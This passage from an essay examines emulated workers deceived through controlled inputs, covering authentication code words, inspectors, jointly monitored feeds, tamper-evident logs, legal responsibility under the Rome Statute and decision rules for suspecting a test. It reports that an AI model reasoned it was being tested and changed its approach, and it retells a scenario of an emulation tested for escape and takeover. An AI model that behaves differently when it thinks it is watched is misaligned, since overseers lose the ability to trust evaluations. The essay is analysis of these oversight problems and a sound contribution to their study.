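An emulation already knows that it lives in a simulation, but the planner needs to find out whether Harbour exists outside it. Chalmers, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, argues that people in a perfect simulation would be right about most things. On this view, her desk is a real desk, though it consists of data. Her belief about Harbour is still false, because Harbour is a place outside the simulation where people live. An ordinary employee could check by taking a bus there, but the planner has to rely on what someone else tells her.

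### A brother's code word

Suppose the planner's brother learns about Harbour and writes to warn her. His letter has to pass through the controller's software, which can delete it, rewrite it or replace it with a cheerful one. Nobody has ever had to authenticate a message to an emulation, so any answer to how she could tell whether a letter is genuine has to be inferred from how ordinary codes work.

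People on the internet use digital signatures. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a long number from the text of the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits the text. Changing a single letter spoils the fit, and without the secret key it is practically impossible to calculate a number that fits.

This protects the planner only if she can trust the computer that does the checking. She sees only the word "valid" on a screen, and the controller can put that word under any message. He could also give her a public key of his own and tell her it belongs to her brother.

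To do the check herself, she could memorise her brother's public key before the scan. The key isn't secret, so the controller would gain nothing by stealing it. But for one common type of signature, the key is a 617-digit number, and the check involves 17 multiplications of numbers that long. That is more than six million single-digit multiplications by the method taught in schools. She couldn't do them in her head, and any notepad she used would be part of the controller's software.

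She can at least recognise a code word without a computer. Before the scan, she and her brother might agree that his real letters will contain the word "heron". The controller might find the word by reading her memories from the scan, but not if brains remain as poorly understood as Hanson expects. He could instead guess, by showing a copy of her a forged letter with a likely word, watching whether it trusts the letter, and trying the next word on another copy. If copies are as cheap as Shulman imagines, he could get through the whole dictionary. A phrase of six words chosen at random from a list of 7,776 would stop this, because there are more than 10²³ such phrases.

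The controller can also wait until the brother uses the phrase. It then passes through the controller's software, which lets him copy it into letters he writes himself or keep it and replace the text around it. To prevent this, the worker and her brother would need to decide beforehand what the phrase means and use it only once. They might agree that it means "I have checked, and the work is what they told you", and that she will stop work if it hasn't arrived within a month. The controller can't forge a phrase he has never seen, and blocking it would lead her to stop work.

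The controller might still defeat this arrangement by tricking a copy into revealing the phrase, perhaps by staging her release and having a false brother ask for it at the door. To prevent this, she would have to refuse to tell anyone the phrase, even her real brother. If the phrase does arrive, the controller learns it too. He can then start an earlier copy of her that is still waiting for it, put that copy to work on something terrible, and show it the phrase.

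The phrase is also no more reliable than the brother's check. He can visit Harbour, but he cannot know that his sister's orders control its water unless somebody lets him trace them out of the computer.

### Someone to check both ends

An inspector could find out the truth by comparing what the planner sees with what is really happening, and then tracing what her orders do. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that society will need to be able to govern what happens on any computer that can house a mind, including privately owned ones. They suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access, report only whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories to keep the owner's legitimate secrets private. If its source code were open, everyone could check how it worked.

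An inspector who examined only the planner's surroundings would find a healthy woman in a pleasant office, filling a lake. The inspector would also need to visit Harbour, or see it through cameras the controller didn't operate. A digital inspector would get its information through software, as the planner does. If it ran on the controller's machines, he could deceive it too, so it would need to run on hardware he couldn't access.

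Shulman's jointly inspected feeds are meant to solve this problem for two states that distrust each other. Each state contributes copies of its own loyal emulations to a team that monitors for treaty violations. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all its members inspect the team's sensory input. Each member can separately alert the outside world, but only with short, public messages, which make it hard to hide a code. The states also regularly reset the team to an earlier saved version, so that neither has to fear what the monitors have learned about it.

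This method protects monitors from false information, but it could also protect workers. The planner's feed could require approval from both her employer and somebody with reason to distrust the employer, such as a trade union or a competitor. The second party would also have to be competent. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that two rivals build together to enforce an agreement, and warn that the method fails if one side can't detect a hidden flaw that the other has put in. The weaker side, which here would probably be the union, could design the system and let the stronger side inspect it, but only if it can design one good enough for the job.

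Monitors who are returned to a saved state after each inspection, like the planner's daily copies, can't build up suspicion from small signs. They might catch a forged document but miss a pattern that takes three months to appear. One remedy would be to let them pass a running estimate to their successors, as a single number that reveals very little about the state they are inspecting.

Private contact with outsiders would let the planner ask her own questions. She could send her brother to an address in Harbour and ask what he found there. The channel would have to run on equipment that the controller could not read or alter, and someone would have to confirm that it led to her brother. Employers would object, with some reason, because a worker with a private line can also give away trade secrets. Shulman's rule that messages be short and public would address this objection, but it would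 also let the controller read her questions and prepare for the answers.

Tamper-evident records could let investigators establish what the planner had been told, but they would not stop a deception while it was going on. The software would log everything it showed her and everything she ordered. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone altered one entry, the later codes would no longer match. The controller would have to send the latest code to an outsider every day, because otherwise he could rewrite the entire log. This might deter a controller who expected an investigation, but he could avoid the log by running another copy of her on a machine without one.

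| Safeguard | Who would have to enforce it | What happens if the controller is the state |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | A regulator with the right to enter any data center and visit the places affected | The state appoints the inspectors or declares the site secret |
| Jointly inspected feeds | Two parties with opposed interests, each able to raise the alarm | They fail unless one party is beyond the state's reach |
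| Private contact | A court or regulator that controls the equipment | The state cuts the line or arrests the person at the other end |
| Tamper-evident records | An outsider who keeps the daily codes, and a court that can demand the log | The state classifies the log or runs unrecorded copies |

All four depend on computers that can resist interference. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that open development would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively think that good security is achievable. A tamper-proof machine would protect the planner's feed if the inspectors had sealed it, but it would keep the inspectors out if the controller had sealed it. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

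### Promises to an AI

AI developers may face a similar problem when they want an AI system to believe them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to AIs it has to restrict for safety, and that developers could save copies of early systems in order to compensate them later. A developer might want to promise this compensation in advance, perhaps in return for the AI's honesty about its goals. But the AI would learn of the promise through inputs the developer controls, and it might suspect a test. According to the page on simulated worlds, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and changed its approach. If developers use fake offers as tests, AIs will have good reason to doubt real offers.

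The AI's problem is harder than the planner's in two ways. An honest inspector could tell the planner today whether anyone lives in Harbour, but the AI needs to know what a company will do in ten years, which no inspector can verify. It would need some assurance that the company will be made to pay, such as money held by a third party, and would then have to trust its information about the third party. The planner also has decades of memories that the controller had no part in, including which people and institutions keep their word, whereas an AI knows its developer's reputation only from data that the developer selected.

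### When the state controls the feed

If a company runs the planner, a government can send inspectors, protect her private line and punish anyone who falsifies the log. If the government runs her, it would have to enforce these rules against itself. Independent courts and a free press might make it do so in a water department, but they usually have much less access to secret police or military work, where a government has more reason to deceive its staff. When General Xu refused to march on Beijing, China's leaders disconnected the telephones to stop unwelcome conversations.

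Shulman's arrangement is the only one of the four designed for this case, because its second party is a foreign power that the government can't dismiss or arrest. The government would have to give that power's monitors access to its computers, which it would probably do only in exchange for the same access abroad. The monitors would also be looking for treaty violations, so unless the treaty protected the people of Harbour, they could watch the planner cut off Harbour's water and have nothing to report.

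## Who is responsible, and what should a worker who may be deceived do?

If the safeguards fail, the water planner keeps filling her lake, and people in Harbour die because of her orders. Criminals have long tricked others into committing their crimes, so courts have ways of deciding who is to blame. Those methods are less useful to a worker who suspects a trick and has to decide what to do.

### The person behind the act

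In 1840 an English court convicted Catherine Michael of murdering her baby. Wanting him dead, she had given the woman nursing him a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Lawyers call the boy an innocent agent, someone who is used to commit a crime without knowing the facts that make it one. If Siti Aisyah's account of the airport killing is true, she was an innocent agent too.

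The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The court's judges explained the rule in 2008 in the case of two Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. According to the Case Matrix Network, an online legal reference that quotes the decision, the person used to commit the crime is typically not fully responsible, for example because of a mistaken belief or duress. But the judges also recognised a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator", who controls somebody who is also guilty. An emulation's controller would therefore not escape responsibility by proving that the planner had guessed the truth.

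The International Criminal Court's 2008 decision also covers leaders of organisations whose members obey almost automatically. A workforce of copies might fit this description, since the controller could replace any copy that objected. But such control can be hard to prove. The court eventually acquitted Ngudjolo and convicted Katanga only of contributing to the crimes.

A person is guilty of committing a crime through someone else only if he knows the facts that give him control, as another Case Matrix Network page explains. The programmer who maintains the dictionary that turns Harbour into a lake knows those facts. A minister who orders the siege may not know that anyone is deceiving the planner, but he is still guilty of ordering it. If he asks only for "fewer incidents by spring" and leaves the method to others, whether he is guilty of ordering a crime depends on how likely he knew a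 crime was. In the Blaškić case, which the Case Matrix Network also quotes, the appeal judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who gives an order must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will follow, and that awareness of a slight risk is not enough.

The Rome Statute covers only "natural persons", so the International Criminal Court could try the managers of a company that ran emulations but not the company. Nobody has decided whether an emulation is a natural person. If it isn't, the court could not try an emulation that planned the killings, and the controller might not have acted "through another person". He would then have used a machine to kill people, and using a machine is not a defense.

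### Three planners

What the planner knew affects her own guilt more than the controller's. She might firmly believe the lake is real. She might suspect that people live there but have had no chance to check. Or she might have the same suspicion and decline when a colleague offers to show her a file about Harbour.

The statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise. Article 30 defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses someone only if it removes this mental element. Under Article 33, people who acted on an order can use it as a defense only if they had a legal duty to obey, they didn't know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

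| Planner | Controller (Article 25) | Mistake of fact (Article 32) | Superior orders (Article 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully deceived | Guilty of committing the crime through her | Excuses her | She doesn't need it |
| Suspicious | Guilty, whether or not she is | Probably excuses her unless she is almost certain | Available only if she had a legal duty to obey and the order was not manifestly unlawful |
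| Declined to ask | Guilty, whether or not she is | Unclear | The same, and a court may doubt that she "did not know" |

Judges at the court once disagreed about whether knowingly accepting a serious risk was enough for guilt, but later decisions have required near certainty. A planner who thought it as likely as not that she was starving people might therefore be acquitted, though few of us would call her blameless.

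The planner who declined to ask is a harder case. Under Article 28, a civilian superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes if he "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and a military commander if he "should have known". The statute has no such rule for subordinates, which is reasonable where superiors are better placed to find out. Many national courts are stricter with everyone, including subordinates. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A planner who refused the file might meet that test, though failing to open a folder on a crowded desk probably wouldn't be enough.

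Whether a deceived worker is guilty also depends on the kind of lie she is told. If the controller says that Harbour is a lake, the planner doesn't know she is hurting anyone. But if he says that enemy troops hold the district and a short siege will save lives, she knows she is cutting off water to civilians. Deliberately starving civilians is a war crime under the statute in wars between states, and a later amendment extends this to civil wars for countries that accept it. Her mistake is then about whether the siege is justified, which is no excuse under Article 32, so she can be guilty even though she was deceived.

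### Orders that don't look illegal

The rule on manifestly unlawful orders assumes that the person receiving an order can see what is wrong with it. A recent American dispute shows how much this assumption leaves out. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds made a video telling service members, "you can refuse illegal orders". President Trump called this seditious and punishable by death. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have reduced his rank and pension.

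Rizzo reports in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* that a grand jury declined to indict the six lawmakers and, two days later, on 12 February 2026, a federal judge blocked Hegseth's proceedings against Kelly. At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to side with Kelly. One observed that the Naval Academy teaches every student to refuse illegal orders, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

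The lawsuit concerns what a retired officer may say, but for a serving soldier the harder problem is working out which orders are illegal. Rizzo reports that Kelly's own lawyers said military law presumes orders lawful unless they are "patently illegal", such as an order to commit a crime. Cole (2026), in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*, notes that the video named no particular orders. But the lawmakers released it while the head of US Southern Command and allies including Britain were questioning whether American strikes on suspected drug boats were legal.

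A crew member ordered to fire on one of these boats can see that there are people aboard. She may not know whether they are smugglers, because the evidence is secret. Even if they are, whether the government may kill them this way is a legal question, and press reports in late 2025 said the Justice Department had set out its argument in a classified opinion. If her officers tell her that lawyers have approved the strike, she has no way to judge the lawyers' reasoning. If she refuses and a court finds the order lawful, she can go to prison. She also has less freedom than Kelly to discuss her doubts. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of Howard Levy, an Army doctor who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey orders to deploy during the Vietnam War.

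Secrecy about facts and secrecy about legal advice prevent refusal in different ways. Even if the crew member sees everything that happens to the boat, her commanders can withhold the legal advice and leave her unable to tell whether the order is justified, which is one of the six beliefs. An emulation's controller could do the same and also change what the emulation sees, so he could keep almost any order from looking patently illegal. He could also block the video, which contains no secrets but might remind her that she can refuse.

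### Blame for not knowing

A court has to decide whether to punish the planner. Moral philosophers also ask whether she deserves blame, and they disagree about whether to blame people who could have known better.

Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The latest issue of his medical journal had warned of this danger, but he hadn't read it. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act" because it left him unaware of the danger when he treated the baby. She asks whether he is to blame only for not reading the journal or also for the injury, which he was trying to prevent.

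Gideon Rosen takes the search for an earlier fault further in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). To blame the doctor for not reading, we have to think he knew he ought to read. If he didn't know that, we need an even earlier fault, and the search ends only when we find him doing something he knew was wrong. Since such moments are hard to identify, Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that someone who acted in ignorance is to blame.

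On this view, a clerk who thinks "I should open that folder, but I'd rather not" is to blame for what follows, but one who forgets about the folder may not be. Experiments on wilful ignorance found that an observer often can't tell the two apart. A copy started this morning has had little time to neglect anything, but it remembers agreeing to the scan. If the original person knew she should ask who would check the controller's honesty, and signed up without asking, that could be a benighting act that left every copy ignorant.

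Rosen applies the same reasoning to moral ignorance. A slave owner in the ancient world, where hardly anyone questioned slavery, may have had no reason to think it was wrong, and so may not be to blame. Elizabeth Harman disagrees in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She argues that someone who does a serious wrong while believing it permissible usually cares too little about what makes it wrong, and that this lack of concern is blameworthy however he came by the belief.

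For the fully deceived planner, their disagreement makes no difference. Her mistake is about whether people live in Harbour, and a careful person in her position would have made it too. The disagreement would matter for the clerk if he knew about the labor camp but had learned from years of invented news that dissidents deserve it. Rosen could excuse him if he never had reason to question that belief. Harman might reply that he knows people are starving and doesn't mind. Her reply is convincing if he has heard the prisoners' side and doesn't care, but less so if his controller has invented thousands of crimes for the dissidents, because much of his mistake is then factual.

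Blameless people may still have something to regret. In *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him by saying, rightly, that he couldn't have prevented it, but Williams thinks we would be uneasy about a driver who accepted this too readily. The driver feels what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and it may lead him to want to make amends.

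The planner would feel this sort of regret if she learned about Harbour, even if everyone told her truthfully that it wasn't her fault. She might want to testify, or to help restore the water. But her controller could replace her with a copy from before the siege, leaving nobody who remembered giving the orders. This would spare her some pain, but it would also take away her chance to respond to what she had done.

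### Does testing wrong the worker?

The deceived worker may be a victim too, along with the people outside. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, make this case with a story set in 2080 about an emulation called Emma. A fictional company, OpenMind, builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, whereas the clerk and the planner are each a copy of one person. OpenMind wants to be sure that she won't turn against humanity, so it repeatedly lets her think that she has escaped into the real world and can copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, OpenMind erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. Later it gives groups of her copies apparent opportunities to overthrow humanity or inform on each other.

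Bradley and Saad list deception among ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma. They argue that OpenMind deceives her about nearly everything, over an enormous span of subjective time, and mostly for other people's benefit. This argument doesn't rely on the view that lying is always wrong. We think people can do wrong by telling much smaller lies, such as inventing a military record to gain some advantage. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, even mentions, without defending it, the possible view that an emulated life so deceived about its situation would have no value.

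OpenMind has a serious argument for deceiving Emma. If she knows she is being tested, she can behave well until her release and then do as she likes, so only a test she mistakes for reality shows how she would act when free. Shulman's staged tests depend on the same principle. Emma could do enormous harm, and deceiving her may be a small wrong compared with finding out too late. OpenMind could also argue that less scrupulous companies would overtake it if it took the time to treat her properly.

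Bradley and Saad accept that making a mind like Emma's safe may require deception, and they see this as a reason to delay creating one. They point out that people have justified many atrocities by the benefits to their own group, so we should set a very high bar for harming one individual to help others. The argument about competitors is partly self-fulfilling, because if every company acts on it, they create the race they fear. When discussing the destruction of dangerous copies, Bradley and Saad add that OpenMind can hardly plead self-defense against a danger it created, and this seems to apply to deception too. They leave open whether anything could justify treating Emma this way, but they hold that OpenMind has to show that something does.

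Bradley and Saad doubt that consent solves the problem, because Emma can't agree in advance to the process that creates her, and she can't give informed consent to something that requires keeping her uninformed. The objection is weaker for copies of an adult who agreed before her scan. A virologist could accept that her employer will sometimes test her in false scenes without telling her when, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo. But her consent would have limits, and she could fairly say she had never agreed to tests that included years of invented bereavement.

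Neither consent nor safety excuses the planner's controller. OpenMind's deception of Emma is defensible because it is meant to find out whether she would do something terrible, so that OpenMind can prevent it. The controller deceives the planner to make sure that she does something terrible, so the same argument counts against him, even if he calls it safety testing and uses the same software.

### Turning a conscience against itself

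The controller may also wrong the planner in a way that is separate from the lie. Suppose he tells her that one of the two factories makes medicines, and she works late and checks every figure because she wants sick people to get their drugs. Her concern for them then makes the siege of Harbour more effective.

To see whether this adds anything, imagine that he tells the same lie to a second planner, who is working for the money and wouldn't have minded starving Harbour. The harm to Harbour is the same, but he seems to have treated the conscientious planner worse. He used her best qualities to make her do something she would have tried very hard to avoid. The second planner could complain that he lied to her, but she would have been willing to share his purpose if he had told her about it.

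Part of the difference is that the conscientious planner would be devastated to find out. But even if neither she nor the indifferent worker ever finds out, deceiving her still seems worse to me, and it probably will to anyone who thinks people can be harmed by things they never learn about.

Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will see no difference.

### How sure must she be?

The planner who suspects something has to act before any court or philosopher can help her. A simple rule is to refuse when the expected harm is greater than the good that refusing would lose. If *p* is the probability that the job does real harm, *H* the size of the harm and *G* the good lost, she should refuse when

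*p* × *H* > *G*

Suppose her plan will kill 500 people if Harbour is a district. Suppose also that if she stops work, the pumps fall back on a crude schedule, and the disruption does as much damage as ten deaths. She should then refuse once *p* exceeds 10/500, or 2%. In the earlier example of the twelve odd days, she would pass 2% on the second day.

The rule of refusing whenever the expected harm exceeds the expected good breaks down when the stakes are high. A virologist's research might save 1,000 lives as a vaccine or kill a million people as a weapon. Under the rule, she should refuse if the chance of a weapon is above one in a thousand, but someone whose senses run through another person's software can rarely be that sure the work is safe. She would have to refuse nearly all important work, including the vaccine, and anyone could stop a vaccine program by sending her a frightening rumor.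 If every emulated worker followed the rule, the people who depend on them would suffer.

But refusal is rarely the only alternative. The planner could send 10 million litres a day to the supposed lake. That is a quarter of what Harbour needs, enough to keep people alive, and powering it would take only 3.3 million litres from the Hill factory's 40 million. If the lake is real, she has wasted a little water. She can also ask why the lake must come last and see how the controller responds. An honest employer might be puzzled or annoyed, but would have little reason to forbid such a small precaution. The virologist has fewer options, because she can't make a weapon slightly less deadly without knowing what it is.

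### Is it probably a test?

The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the controller tests his staff so often that, when the signs point to a siege, a test is 999 times as likely as a real siege. The planner's *p* is then one in a thousand, and the expected harm is half a death, well below the ten deaths that refusing seems to cause, so she carries on. Under this rule, a controller could get her to do anything by running enough tests first.

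Her mistake is to discount the harm for the chance of a test without discounting the good. In a test nobody in Harbour goes thirsty, but nobody loses anything when she stops the pumps either. If *r* is the chance that the situation is real, and *q* is the chance that the work is harmful if it is real, she should compare *r* × *q* × *H* with *r* × *G*. The *r* cancels, so she should refuse when

*q* × *H* > *G*

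The same result follows from considering a thousand days that look exactly alike to her, 999 of them tests and one a siege. She has to adopt one policy for all of them. If she carries on, 500 people die, and if she stops, at most ten do. The number of tests doesn't affect this choice, but the number of innocent working days that look the same does, because ten people die each time she stops on one. If there are more than 50 such days for every siege, she should carry on, which is the 2% threshold again.

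The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a similar puzzle in 1997 about an absent-minded driver. He has to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. Since the exits look identical, he can't plan to drive past one and turn off at the other. An emulation is in this position more literally, because a controller can run copies of her in the test and in the real job at the same time, and copies that start from the same state and see the same things will act the same way.

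What a worker does in a test can have real consequences, because an examiner is watching. Stopping an apparent atrocity should count in her favor if the examiner wants trustworthy workers, but it may keep him from using her if he wants ruthless ones. An examiner might also check whether she deserts her post over a flimsy rumor. The same policy covers this, because she does whatever the evidence would justify if the situation were real. Even so, an examiner who dislikes her answer may delete that copy or rewind it.

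The argument is weaker when the simulation has value of its own. Suppose a controller tells an emulated commander that she is in an exercise, and that each exercise improves her skills enough to prevent one death. A thousand exercises would save 1,000 lives, so even if one were secretly a real battle in which she killed 500 civilians, her best single policy would be to keep taking part. But she has only the controller's word for both figures. A murderer could give her the same figures as an honest trainer, so she would need an outside inspector to tell her which one she was working for.
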